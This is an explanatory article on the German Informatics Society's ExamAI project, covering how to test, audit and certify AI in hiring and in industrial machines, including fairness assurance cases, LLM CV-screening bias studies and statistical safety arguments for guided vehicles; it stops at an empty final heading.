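# ExamAI: the Gesellschaft für Informatik's project on testing and auditing AI systems at work

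## What ExamAI was and what it set out to test

ExamAI ("ExamAI – KI Testing & Auditing") was a German research project that ran from March 2020 to November 2021 and studied how to test, audit and certify artificial intelligence in the workplace. The Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI, the German Informatics Society), Germany's professional association of computer scientists, led the project, and the Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs funded it. The team examined personnel management, where software assesses applicants or matches staff to jobs, and industrial production, where robots and driverless vehicles work near people. In either field, a bad system can harm someone who had no part in choosing it, such as an applicant it wrongly screens out or a worker it injures.

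The ministry funded ExamAI through its Policy Lab Digital, Work and Society, which follows technological and social trends and develops policy in response. The German Informatics Society's *ExamAI* page describes the project as part of the AI Observatory, a larger Policy Lab programme that the ministry set up in the same month that ExamAI began. According to the federal government's reply to a parliamentary question, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Denkfabrik Digitale Arbeitsgemeinschaft* (2025), the Observatory's task was to study how AI affects productivity, job quality, skills and inequality, identify early where policy needs to act, and work out practical solutions with firms. The reply also lists the negotiations on the EU's 2024 AI Act among the Policy Lab's work. ExamAI's funder was therefore close to the law-making that the project hoped to inform, though the reply does not link any provision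 of the Act to the project.

### Partners and work packages

GI had four partners: Saarland University, the Technical University of Kaiserslautern, the applied research institute Fraunhofer IESE (the Institute for Experimental Software Engineering) and the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. The project page does not list each partner's tasks, but other documents describe some of them. Fraunhofer IESE was responsible for human-machine cooperation in industrial production. Kaiserslautern contributed its Algorithm Accountability Lab, where Marc Hauer worked on turning ethical requirements, such as protection against discrimination, into tests that developers write before they write the software. *Vorstellung des Projekts „KI Testing & Auditing“*, the abstract of a talk by Hauer and Nikolas Becker, presented first thoughts on that method. Becker worked at GI and co-wrote the project's audit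 framework and its study of technical standards. The standards study appears on Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's website as *AI at work*. None of these sources describes a separate area of work for Saarland University.

The team divided the work into six packages. It began by choosing use cases, so that later work would refer to recognisable systems. In the second package it surveyed international, European and German technical standards, both in force and in preparation. The third covered the law that applied to AI at work. Towards the end of the project the team also examined the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act to identify the requirements for developers and users. Packages four and five, the core of the project, dealt with the possibilities for testing, auditing and certifying AI systems. In the sixth the team discussed its policy recommendations in workshops with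 experts from several disciplines and then published them in two policy briefs.

ExamAI had eleven use cases. Seven were in personnel management, from suggestions on job platforms to predictions of who is about to resign, and four were in production. A typical personnel case was a chatbot that answers employees' questions to the personnel department. One worry in production was that a cobot, a collaborative robot built to work beside people without a fence, might behave incorrectly.

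### Why a learned component is hard to test

A chatbot and a robot arm can both contain a part whose behaviour no programmer wrote down. Programmers do write out the behaviour of ordinary software, so if a payroll program deducts the wrong tax, a developer can in principle trace the calculation to the faulty line and correct it.

*Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts* (Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues, 2021), which ExamAI partly funded, uses the term "data-driven component" for a component whose model a learning algorithm derives from a sample of data. People usually cannot read the resulting model as a set of rules. The paper's example is a component that recognises traffic signs on German roads. Developers supply photographs labelled with the right answers instead of specifying what a stop sign looks like from every angle and in every light.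 The labels define the expected behaviour only for the photographs in the sample, and no one can fully guarantee what the component will do with any other photograph.

Testing every possible input is impossible. Even a tiny greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, can take about 10^2466 forms. Ordinary programs also have too many possible inputs to test them all, but a tester can read the program's specification and code, sort the inputs into groups that the program handles alike, and try a few from each group. This shortcut is unsafe with a learned model, because a small change in the input can lead to a large change in the output.

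Waltl and Becker also point out in *KI-Audit in der Arbeitswelt*, the project's framework for auditing AI, that nobody can predict how a trained model will behave from the dataset alone or from a complete description of the algorithm. The algorithm leaves many variables open, and only training on the data sets their values. They assume that an unchanged model gives the same output for the same input, so a tester can repeat an experiment. Systems that go on learning in use are an exception, since the model keeps changing. The assumption is also less reliable now because chatbots built on large language models usually choose their words partly at random. A tester may have to ask the same question many times to find out how often the answer is wrong.

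That leaves statistical evidence. A requirement for a learned component has to be stated as a probability, such as "recognises stop signs with a probability of 91%". Jöckel and colleagues add that a tester can also demand a level of confidence, for instance 99.9% confidence that the true accuracy is at least 95%. The confidence level guards against a lucky sample. If the true accuracy were exactly 95%, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row would be 0.95^*n*, which first falls below 0.001 at *n* = 135. A tester who draws 135 photographs at random and sees no error has therefore met the requirement. With one error, the tester needs 181 photographs in total.

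This calculation holds only for the conditions in which the photographs were taken. Jöckel and colleagues call these conditions the target application scope, meaning the circumstances in which the component is supposed to work. If the scope includes winter roads but the sample has no snow-covered signs, the 135 correct answers provide no evidence of how the component performs on such signs. It is also not always easy to notice when a running system has left its scope. A probability with a confidence level is an unfamiliar kind of proof for engineers who are used to showing that a protective function works. This may explain a remark by KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standard-setting. In its *ExamAI* notice, KAN writes that, according to the project's final report, a cultural shift in how people demonstrate safety is probably needed.

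### Test, audit, certificate, conformity assessment, assurance case

No single check can establish whether such a system is good enough, so ExamAI worked with several. People often confuse these checks in public debate. The personnel chatbot that Waltl and Becker use as an example throughout their framework helps distinguish them.

A **test** means running a system or component on chosen inputs and comparing the result with the required one. In Waltl and Becker's story, employees notice that the chatbot has given a wrong answer. Colleagues in the IT department ask the question repeatedly in slightly different words, watch how the answers change, and discover that the chatbot does not recognize some of the company's abbreviations. They then decide to build a fixed set of common questions with expected answers, so that they can test later versions on the same questions.

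An **audit** is a systematic, documented examination of a system, and of how people built and ran it, against stated criteria. The chatbot's auditor would look at the test results and also ask who set the requirements, which supplier provides the part that words the answers, and what happens to the questions employees type in. In the story, an employee goes through the stored questions and finds names and e-mail addresses that the chatbot does not need for its answers. Testing the answers would not have revealed this, because they could all have been correct. Management and the works council (the employees' elected representatives) agree to stop using personal data for future queries.

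Waltl and Becker take their definition of an audit from a standard of the engineering association IEEE, which requires the examination to be independent of development. They also accept self-assessment, in which the unit that builds the system judges it, as a special form of internal audit, but it is hard to see how this meets the definition. They concede that self-assessment leaves room for a conflict of interest and may be less credible.

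**Certification** is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. It reports the outcome of an audit or test, and in many cases the certifying body needs accreditation, which confirms that it has the necessary technical and organisational ability. A buyer has to check what the certificate covers, because a vendor's certificate for quality management is very little evidence that its chatbot answers questions about parental leave correctly.

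**Conformity assessment** is the procedure a manufacturer uses to show that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale in the EU. A vendor may seek a certificate for commercial reasons, but the law decides which products need a conformity assessment. A chatbot that only answers questions about leave is not a high-risk system under the AI Act and doesn't need one. If the vendor adds a function that filters job applications, the product becomes high-risk and the Act requires an assessment.

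An **assurance case** is a structured argument, based on evidence and stated assumptions, that a system meets a requirement in a given context of use. Suppose the company wants to claim that the chatbot will not mislead employees about their leave. The argument could cite the results on the fixed set of questions. It could add a safeguard that the employees in Waltl and Becker's story propose, which is to withhold any answer when the model's confidence is very low. It would also have to state the assumption that employees ask in German, since a new colleague in the story finds that the chatbot cannot handle English. An auditor can then examine whether the test results and other evidence support the claim.

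### What two professions mean by a test

Software engineers and data scientists did not share an understanding of the word "test". Software engineers drew their vocabulary from decades of standards, while data scientists had developed their own ways of evaluating models. Jöckel and colleagues considered this mismatch a major obstacle to cooperation. They took the established terms of software testing and looked for the counterpart of each in work on learned models.

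| Term | In software engineering | For a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Test object | Program code or another executable item | The trained model, since a check of the training algorithm alone does not show what the model has learned |
| Specification | A complete and verifiable description of the required behaviour | The task, its scope and the required quality, while the behaviour itself comes from data |
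| Test case | Inputs, conditions and an expected result, designed for a particular purpose | One data point with its correct answer, such as a photograph and the type of sign it shows |
| Coverage | The share of the selected test requirements that the test cases address | Often left undefined, sometimes based on conditions such as rain or on how many of a network's neurons the data activate |
| When to stop | Often when coverage reaches a set level | Mostly when the test data run out |
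| Report | Failed cases and the coverage achieved | An overall figure such as accuracy |

The reports differ because developers correct software and trained models in different ways. A software engineer wants to know which cases failed because each failure can lead to a fault that someone can fix. Jöckel and colleagues find nothing equivalent to a fault in a trained model. Developers can rarely tell from a wrong output whether the training data, the settings or the training process caused it, so a list of failed cases is of limited use. If the model misses its target, they have to build a new one. They also need new test data, because they could otherwise build the new model using what they know of the old data, which would make its score look better than it should. New test data is hard to produce because people mostly attach the correct answers by hand, the answers are sometimes ambiguous,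 and in some fields they take a long time to arrive. For example, doctors can find out whether a cancer therapy worked only by observing the patient.

Work on learned models separates two activities that software engineers often combine in one test run. "Analysis" is the search for weak points so that developers can improve the model, and "testing" measures whether the finished model meets its requirements.

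The comparison is based on the experience of five authors from the two fields. They did not survey practitioners, and they offered the comparison as a basis for discussion. It covers only components that learn from examples with known answers. A chatbot that composes free text fits less well, because a question about leave can have many acceptable answers, and somebody must decide which ones count as correct.

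The row on coverage matters most to a company that buys AI. A personnel manager who reads that a product "was tested" and reached 96% accuracy may take "tested" in the engineer's sense and assume that someone deliberately chose difficult cases. Commonly, the developers have drawn a representative sample and defined no test requirements. To define them, someone who knows the field has to list the conditions that could cause the model to make errors, and according to Jöckel and colleagues, this often does not happen explicitly in practice. The snow-covered sign is then missing from the data, and the manager cannot tell this from the accuracy figure.

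## How to audit an AI system used in hiring

An auditor of personnel software first needs to know how the software affects people. ExamAI's team described seven typical uses, and Waltl and Becker name the main risks of each.

| Use case | What the software does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions on job platforms | Matches job seekers with vacancies | It disadvantages some groups before a recruiter has seen anyone |
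| Personality assessment from a CV | Pre-selects applicants from their documents, or from speech and gestures in a video | Nobody can tell which features decided the result |
| Background checks | Gathers data on a person from many systems | It confuses people who have common names |
| Chatbot of the personnel department | Answers employees' questions | It gives outdated answers or handles personal data carelessly |
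| Internal job matching | Compares employees' or candidates' profiles with open posts | It misreads technical terms and job titles that have changed |
| Prediction of resignations | Estimates who may leave, from signs such as stress or frustration | Managers misjudge people on the basis of sensitive data |
| Shift allocation for gig workers | Plans working hours and workload | Workers have no say in schedules they cannot understand |

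Job titles are a less obvious source of discrimination than names or photographs. In 1985 a female nurse in Germany was called a "Krankenschwester". The official title has changed twice since then and is now "Pflegefachfrau" or "Pflegefachmann". Software that does not recognise the old feminine title as the same occupation may pass over experienced women.

### Five levels, from the purpose to the single decision

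Waltl and Becker divide an AI system into five levels with three parts each. They want the auditor to examine all of them, because a bad decision shows up at the last level but its cause may be at any other level.

The first level is the use case, which consists of stakeholders, requirements and documentation. The auditor asks who commissioned the system and who pays for it, how the company arrived at its requirements, whether they conflict with data protection or equal-treatment law, and whether the documentation is current. In the chatbot story, the company finds that the answers do not use gender-neutral wording. The documentation shows that the wording comes from a cloud provider's component, version 0.9, and describes the interfaces, so the company can replace only that component. The auditor also looks for unwritten requirements. If a company never required its hiring software to treat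 applicants with a career break fairly, its testers have no reason to check whether it does.

The life cycle comes next and consists of governance, development and operation. Auditors often examine software at a single moment, but a large system may receive several updates a day. They therefore need to know who owns the system, whether someone checks that each new requirement is legal, and how the company notices failures. In the story, employees begin to ask the chatbot about short-time work, a subject its developers had not considered. The operations team sees that such questions are increasing and the model's confidence is falling, so it arranges further training with new data. Hiring software can go wrong in the same way when a company starts to recruit for a new kind of job. The company then depends even more on monitoring, because rejected applicants are not around to report odd results.

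At the third level, the auditor examines the algorithms, data and infrastructure of the algorithmic decision-making (ADM) system itself. Typical questions are where the data came from, whether the company may use them for this purpose, and whether anyone considered transparency when choosing the algorithm. Two faults in the chatbot look similar to an employee but have different causes. In the first, the chatbot interprets the question correctly but refers the employee to the wrong document. The IT department finds that a decision tree, a set of branching rules that people can read, is incomplete, and adds the missing rules. In the second, the chatbot cannot interpret questions about recording working hours because the training data contained no examples of them, so the IT department has to create some and retrain the component. Infrastructure matters mainly for security. When the company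 considers moving the chatbot to rented servers, the IT department sets stricter requirements because the questions can contain sensitive data about employees.

The fourth level is the "decision structure", which is usually the trained model. The auditor examines its accuracy, speed, interpretability and robustness. For this level, Waltl and Becker switch from the chatbot example to a company that uses an AI system to screen CVs. The company expands and begins to receive CVs in a new language. Employees rate many of them by hand and compare their ratings with the system's, using two standard measures. Precision is the share of applicants picked by the system who are suitable, and recall is the share of suitable applicants whom the system picks. Both measures show that the system is useless for the new language, so management stops using it for those CVs.

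The same company's management is surprised when the system rejects an applicant with an unusual but interesting profile. The model is a neural network, so employees cannot read the reason from it. They use LIME, a statistical method that estimates how much each piece of information contributed to one result, and find that the network gave strong negative weight to a doctorate in an unusual subject from a small university abroad. Management is displeased but keeps the system and orders that it display the three most influential criteria with every decision. An auditor should not accept this solution, because a foreign degree can correlate with ethnic origin. The negative weight may therefore be discriminatory, and displaying the criterion would not remove any discrimination.

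Robustness is the system's resistance to faulty or manipulated data. A start-up offers the company a component that would judge from applicants' portraits and social media pictures whether their leisure activities fit the firm. The IT department easily fools a prototype with fictitious applicants and doctored pictures, and management stops the project. It is worrying that the project got as far as a prototype. The company should have stopped it at the first level by asking whether the requirement was legal, and a more robust version would have been no more acceptable.

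The last level is the single decision, with its input, output and metadata (such as the date, the model version and the model's confidence). The auditor asks which attributes went into the decision, whether the company logged them, how the system treats incomplete data and whether a person can review the result. Without the metadata, the company may be unable to reconstruct a rejection, especially if it was running two versions of the model side by side. Changes at other levels can also remove metadata the auditor relied on, for example if developers switch to a kind of algorithm that doesn't supply them.

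Waltl and Becker provide five entries for each of the fifteen parts, 75 in all, and describe the list as a starting point that auditors must adapt. Its main weakness is that it has no pass marks. The framework's definition of an AI audit requires measurable criteria, but auditors have to decide for themselves what counts as a good answer to a question such as how the company checked whether its data were representative. The framework was also based on the literature and had not yet been evaluated in practice when it was published. For readers who want to try the framework, the German Informatics Society lists an English account from 2022, *Auditing and Testing AI*.

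### Who carries out the audit

In an external audit, the examiners belong to a separate organisation that the audited company cannot influence. Waltl and Becker do not count an audit as external if the company hires outsiders to do part of its internal auditing. A company's own audit department can carry out an internal audit. In a self-assessment, the developers' unit may pass the scoring to colleagues elsewhere, as long as it keeps the final responsibility.

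Self-assessment is comparatively cheap, and it makes developers think about critical questions during the project and lets them refine the criteria as they learn. Waltl and Becker also see an advantage in outsiders not receiving the results. That may benefit a company with trade secrets, but a rejected applicant or a works council gains little from an assessment they cannot see. For an external audit, the company has to arrange the examiners' access to data in advance. Any audit that covers all five levels needs staff who can analyse large datasets.

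The best-known self-assessment at the time was ALTAI, the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence. The European Commission's expert group on AI presented it in July 2020 after a trial with more than 350 participants. Its questions cover seven subjects, including human oversight, transparency and non-discrimination. Users of the web version answer "yes", "to some extent", "no" or "don't know", and receive a chart of the system's strengths and weaknesses.

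Waltl and Becker call ALTAI a successful contribution and say it meets its aim of being usable for any AI system. They see its weaknesses as a result of that generality. The questions do not cover the specifics of personnel management and seldom address technical details, and it is unclear who should answer them or at which stage of the life cycle. One question is whether the company's definition of fairness is in common use and whether the company applied it when setting up the system. A company can truthfully answer yes while using a definition that suits it, so an auditor also needs to know which definition the company chose and why.

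### Agreeing on what counts as fair

For many hiring decisions, nobody can say in advance what the right result is, so a tester has nothing to check the system's result against. Computer scientists call this the oracle problem. Hauer, Adler and Zweig proposed a way to work with it in *Assuring Fairness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, written in 2021 as part of ExamAI. They noted that the law contains no formula for the extent of discrimination, while computer scientists had devised about twenty fairness measures, some of which conflict. They also considered a system free of all discrimination impossible in principle. Following safety engineering, they aimed to reduce the risk to an acceptable level for a particular use.

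The first part of the method is acceptance test-driven development (ATDD), a three-phase process in which the people concerned agree on the tests before developers write the software.

1. The company assembles a group. Besides the usual business expert, developer and tester, Hauer and colleagues want lawyers, data scientists, ethicists and members of every group that might suffer discrimination. The participants collect situations that someone could perceive as unfair, and write them down in a form that everyone understands. An entry might describe two applications that differ only in the first name and state that both must receive the same result.
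2. The group looks for a fairness measure that would detect each situation and sets a threshold beyond which it regards the decisions as problematic. If no measure fits a situation, the group records that. It also has to check that the system can meet all the thresholds together.
3. Developers turn the criteria into tests, preferably automatic ones, which they can run again after every change to the software or the model.

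The result depends on who is in the test data. If women make up a tenth of the applicants, errors about women hardly change an average over all applicants. A sample with equal numbers of men and women corrects this but no longer resembles the real applicants, so the group may want a separate threshold for each sample. Hauer and colleagues also describe a test in which the examiner changes the gender in real applications and checks whether the outcome changes.

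The second part is an assurance case, the structured argument introduced earlier. Its main claim, stated together with the context and assumptions, is that the system is "fair enough" for its purpose. Smaller claims support it, each with its own evidence. Some rest on the test results. Others concern how the group chose its measures, so that an outside examiner can challenge the choice as well as the numbers. The assumptions also need checking later. If researchers published a new fairness measure, for example, the company would have to consider whether its old selection still holds.

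### A worked illustration

In an invented example, a company receives applications from 600 men and 400 women, and its software invites 120 of the men and 60 of the women to an interview. Human experts have separately judged 200 of the men and 100 of the women to be qualified.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Invited | 120 (20%) | 60 (15%) |
| Qualified | 200 | 100 |
| Qualified and invited | 100 (50%) | 50 (50%) |

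The software fails a test of equal invitation rates because it invites 20% of men and 15% of women. It passes a test of equal rates among the qualified because it invites half of the qualified men and half of the qualified women. Both results are correct, and they differ because a third of the men but only a quarter of the women count as qualified.

Raising the invitation rate for women to 20% would create another difference between women and men. The company would have to invite 20 more women. If all 20 are qualified, the rate among qualified women rises to 70%, compared with 50% for qualified men. If none of them is qualified, the rates among qualified applicants stay equal, but the software invites 30 of the 300 unqualified women (10%) and 20 of the 400 unqualified men (5%).

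Anyone arguing for equal invitation rates among qualified applicants would have to defend how the experts decided who was qualified. Suppose the experts overlooked 25 suitable women and the software invited none of them. The rate for qualified women would then be 50 out of 125, or 40%, and the software would fail this test too. Anyone arguing for equal invitation rates across all applicants would have to explain why the two groups should be invited at the same rate when their shares of qualified applicants differ, perhaps because the company distrusts its past judgments of qualifications. An assurance case has to contain one of these arguments, so that a lawyer or a works council can challenge it.

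The numbers are also small. With 200 qualified men and 100 qualified women, the two measured rates could be equal by chance even if the true rates differed by about 12 percentage points. Any agreement on a threshold therefore also needs to specify the sample size.

### What the method can and cannot do for applicants

Hauer and colleagues see the record the method produces as its main benefit, because a company can use it to show an auditor or a court why it considered its system fair enough. Automatic tests also protect against unwanted changes when developers retrain the model or alter the code. Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that two groups of experts may reach different results for the same system, that the method does not supply a generally accepted definition of fairness, and that its suitability for wider ethical requirements still needed trials in industry. In *Using Assurance Cases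 to assure the fulfillment of non-functional requirements*, Hauer, Müller-Kress and colleagues (2023) discuss lessons from using the method. Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple (2025) extend the idea in *Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance*, calling for fairness checks at every stage from the first requirements until the system goes out of service.

A more serious weakness of the 2021 paper's running example is its goal of a hiring system fair enough to minimise the risk of lawsuits, because that risk depends on whether applicants are able to sue. Germany's General Equal Treatment Act (AGG) prohibits employers from treating people worse because of characteristics such as gender, ethnic origin, age or disability. It also covers indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral criterion puts one group at a particular disadvantage without good reason. Under section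 22, however, the burden of proof passes to the employer only after claimants have proved facts that suggest discrimination.

A rejected applicant rarely has such facts. She sees only her own rejection, while the difference between 20% and 15% is in the employer's records. She has no reason to ask for those records if she doesn't know that the employer used software to assess her, and asking may not help. In 2012 the European Court of Justice ruled that Galina Meister, a software developer whom a German company had rejected twice, had no right under EU law to learn whether the company had hired someone else, though a court could take a refusal to give any information into account. A company with an unfair system can therefore face little risk of lawsuits, and an expert group that aims only to avoid lawsuits may set its thresholds too low.

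Germany's Federal Anti-Discrimination Commissioner, Ferda Ataman, called on 2 June 2026 for a statutory right to know when an algorithm has turned someone down for a job, a home or an insurance policy, according to the unsigned news report *Algorithmic Bias in Hiring Sparks German Law Overhaul Demands* (2026). Such a right would give applicants a reason to look further, but they would still need someone with access to the figures for all applicants, which is a strong argument for external audits.

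### Two audits of language models that screen CVs

Companies can now ask a general language model to rate CVs without training a model of their own, and researchers have tested such models from outside. An, Huang, Lin and Tai (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five models score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers assigned gender and race at random, so qualifications could not explain differences in average scores. The models scored women higher than comparable men, and Black men lower than others with similar qualifications. At a given cut-off, the bias could change the probability of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

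Hauer, Adler and Zweig describe a test that swaps applicants' genders. It works on the same principle and would have revealed the advantage for women if the sample had been large enough. With separate groups of applicants, a company would need about 6,500 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between invitation rates of 20% and 22%. Swapping the names on the same CVs requires a smaller sample. But a test by gender alone would have missed the disadvantage for Black men. To find it, the expert group would have had to agree in advance to test combinations of characteristics, which is a practical reason to include members of the affected groups.

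Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, varied the instructions that accompany the CV. Earlier experiments had suggested that simply asking a model not to discriminate removed bias. Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Commercial and open models then showed bias despite the request, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. The bias favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

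An expert group could have approved these models if it had agreed to test them by swapping names but had used only a bare instruction. To find the bias, the group would have had to require that the test include the company's real job advertisement and selection limit, and that developers repeat it whenever the personnel department rewrote its instructions.

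## How to argue that AI in an industrial machine is safe

A machine can injure someone within a second of a wrong decision, which leaves no time for the kind of review a rejected job applicant might request. ExamAI's standards study, co-written by Leonie Beining of Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, lists the four mishaps the team chose as its production use cases. In the first, an intelligent cobot installs an air-conditioning compressor incorrectly. In the second, a cobot injures a worker's eye. In the third, an automated guided vehicle, which carries goods through a plant without a driver, hits a worker. In the fourth, route planning for guided vehicles and forklift drivers leads to discrimination. The compressor case is mainly about quality, and the route-planning case raises fairness questions like those in hiring. The project's safety research concentrated on machines that could hurt someone.

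Neither cobots nor guided vehicles need AI to work. A conventional guided vehicle stops when something is in its way, which is safe but slow. Forklift drivers do better because they judge where a person is walking, look for eye contact and understand a wave of the hand. To match them, a vehicle needs a component that has learned to recognise people and gestures from pictures, and a worker's life may then depend on that component.

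### Why the usual safety standard does not fit

Machine builders normally reduce risk in three steps, following the standard ISO 12100. They first remove hazards by design, for instance by fitting a weaker motor, then add protective devices, such as a light barrier that stops the machine, and finally warn users about the remaining risk. Where a protective device depends on electronics or software, they use IEC 61508, the basic standard for functional safety. Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control and protective functions working correctly.

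Under IEC 61508, engineers rate how severe and how likely an accident would be. They use this rating to assign one of four Safety Integrity Levels (SIL), which determines the measures developers choose from the standard's tables. One measure is code review, in which colleagues read a program to find mistakes. In the project's policy brief on industrial AI, *KI in der Industrie absichern & prüfen*, Beining (2021) gives code review as an example of a measure that does not suit AI, because reviewers cannot read a trained network as they would a program.

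Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, see two obstacles to writing new tables for learned components. The first is that the standards never state how effective their measures for software are, so nobody can check whether a new measure for AI is equally good. IEC 61508 does contain target probabilities, but engineers apply them only to random hardware faults, such as a failing relay. They treat software faults as systematic, because a program in the same state fails the same way whenever it receives the same input.

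The second obstacle is that learned components often miss those targets. At SIL 4, the strictest level, a protective function may fail in at most one of 10,000 demands. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of learned models in common classification tasks between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures. The gap is smaller at the lower levels, which tolerate more failures.

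With a better model, the manufacturer would still have to show how good it is. The method used earlier for traffic signs illustrates how many tests this takes. To support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the manufacturer needs 2,995 independent tests without a failure, the smallest *n* for which 0.999^*n* is at most 0.05. For a rate below 1 in a million, it needs about 3 million such tests.

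A single failure raises the number of tests needed from 2,995 to about 4,740. Even a component that fails only once in 10,000 cases, ten times better than required, would by chance show at least one failure in about a quarter of all series of 2,995 tests. The tests must also be independent. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second delivers 3,000 in less than two minutes, but they all show the same aisle, light and people.

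Collision avoidance works continuously, so IEC 61508 limits its dangerous failures per hour. Even the standard's lowest level allows fewer than one in 100,000 hours. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer would need about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, and 100 vehicles running day and night would take four months to reach that total. The manufacturer would have to start again after retraining the model.

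### Building an assurance case for a guided vehicle

ExamAI proposed combining tests with other evidence in an assurance case, a kind of structured argument that the team also used for fairness in hiring. Engineers already write such cases for aircraft, railways, nuclear plants and medical devices, but Adler and Klaes found that practitioners in manufacturing had almost completely neglected them. The invented example below concerns a warehouse vehicle that carries pallets and uses a camera to recognise when a worker waves it through.

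The manufacturer starts with a claim that names the place and the job. Beining gives the model sentence that transport system X in warehouse Y is safe for carrying goods Z. In the example, the claim might be that the vehicle avoids collisions with people well enough while carrying pallets in hall 3. The context then describes the hall's lighting and aisle width, the vehicle's top speed and who may enter. If the company later sends the vehicle into the yard, the case no longer covers it.

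The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones. KAN's *Safety in AI systems* describes each step as a link between a claim and the premises that support it, which then become claims that need their own support. Adler and Klaes would have the manufacturer first show that ordinary software could hardly do the job and that the vehicle limits the consequences of an error. For example, the vehicle could have a conventional scanner that triggers an emergency stop at short range, which makes a collision less severe even when the stop comes too late to prevent it. The manufacturer would turn to the learned component only after that. The component's dangerous error is to report a wave that nobody gave. Missing a real wave only causes a delay, so the claim should be about false signals rather than overall accuracy.

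Each step of the argument depends on assumptions that the manufacturer has to write down. The figure for the vehicle's braking distance is valid only if the floor is dry. A wave has a clear meaning only if everyone in the hall has learned the same signals, and a delivery driver on a first visit may not have.

Evidence forms the bottom level of the argument. Some of it concerns the product, such as results from simulations, trial runs and tests on pictures that developers did not use for training. Other evidence concerns the process, including the developers' qualifications and how they prepared the data. Beining suggests claiming that the team collected enough pictures of workers' gestures, labelled unusual cases as well, and had reviewers check the labels, which an auditor cannot tell from a good test result alone.

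Monitoring continues after the sale. Adler and Klaes attach safety performance indicators to the case's claims and assumptions. These indicators are measurements taken during operation. Suppose the case assumes that the vehicle meets ten people a day, but 200 are logged. Even if the component is as accurate as before, it has twenty times as many opportunities to make a dangerous error as the case assumed, so the manufacturer has to revise the case.

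### Two criteria for "safe enough"

The claim that the vehicle avoids collisions "well enough" requires a definition of "well enough". *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) builds on a structure that the same researchers had proposed a year earlier, which contains two separate criteria. (Michael Kläs appears as "Klaes" in the workshop paper.) The first requires the risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means developers have to keep adding safety measures as long as the benefit justifies the effort. The second requires the probability of a dangerous failure to stay below a fixed target.

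The target can come from either of two principles. Minimum Endogenous Mortality requires that a technical system add no significant risk of death to the risks people already face. It leads to the very low failure rates in existing safety standards. Positive Risk Balance compares the new system with the present situation, so a guided vehicle would have to cause fewer accidents on average than forklift drivers do. This target can be easier to meet. But a vehicle that hits fewer people overall may still overlook crouching people more often than drivers do.

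A manufacturer needs both criteria. A team can do everything reasonable and still end up with a component that is too unreliable, and a target alone can be too lenient. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a warning against operator errors where people have so far accepted the risk without one. Even a warning that often fails to appear is better than none, so the target would be easy to meet, and only ALARP would oblige the developers to keep improving the warning. Beining sees the best prospects for AI in such additional protection, for instance a camera that detects when somebody disables a cobot's conventional safety device.

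The two criteria also require different evidence. Work on building the model and searching for its weak points supports the ALARP claim, but only a test on fresh data can show that the numerical target is met. A correct specification and monitoring in operation support both claims.

### One calculation from four kinds of evidence

In earlier assurance cases for learned components, the numbers came mainly from tests, while the quality of the test data or the presence of a monitor was described only in words. Kläs and colleagues include test results, data quality and monitoring in one calculation. Their simplified example is a component that recognises stop signs on German roads. Its dangerous failure is to miss a sign without warning the vehicle that it might be wrong. The target is to show with 99.99% confidence that the probability of this failure is at most 0.002.

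If tests were the only evidence, the component would have to miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 photographs that each show one sign. A true miss rate of 1 in 500 would produce an average of 200 misses, so the high confidence level makes the limit much stricter.

The car might also leave the component's intended scope, for example by crossing into France. The team estimates the probability of this at 0.0005. Nobody can test everything outside the scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails there. This leaves 0.0015 for failures within the scope.

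Two kinds of checks during operation recover some margin for error. A monitor can flag doubtful results so that the vehicle slows down or prompts the driver to take over. In the example, it catches 85 of about 200 failures, or more than 40%, but the team may count only about 30% at the required confidence. A satellite positioning check can detect that the car is abroad. If half of all use outside the scope happens abroad and the check detects 99% of that half, it catches 49.5% of all use outside the scope.

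The bound on the probability of an undetected dangerous failure is then

*t*(1 − *o* − *d*) + *o*(1 − *g*),

where *t* is the upper limit for the failure rate that the test establishes, *o* the probability of use outside the scope, *d* the share of failures that the monitor catches and *g* the share of out-of-scope use that the vehicle notices. The result must not exceed 0.002.

The test data can also be wrong. If people labelled one photograph in 1,000 incorrectly, every wrong label could, in the worst case, hide a missed sign, so the team has to subtract 0.001 from the permitted value of *t*.

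| Evidence in the calculation | Permitted *t*, labels all correct | Permitted *t*, 1 label in 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| With use outside the scope | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| With the monitor for doubtful results | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| With the positioning check | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

When tests are the only evidence, wrong labels reduce the permitted number of misses from fewer than 149 to fewer than 64. A manufacturer may therefore gain more from having a second person check the labels than from slightly improving the model.

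The least certain number is the probability of use outside the scope, because it depends partly on expert judgement. If the experts had put it at 0.002 instead of 0.0005, it would have used up the whole target, and no test result could have supported the claim without further checks. Kläs and colleagues recommend more advanced detectors that compare new pictures with the test data, but leave these detectors out of the calculation. Measuring how often such a detector works would require a representative sample of everything outside the scope, and no such sample exists. The monitor is also harder to evaluate when the components are good, because fewer failures leave less data on how many of them it catches. The figures in the example are assumptions, and Kläs and colleagues had not yet tried the method on real applications.

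### Hidden assumptions, unknown cases and suppliers

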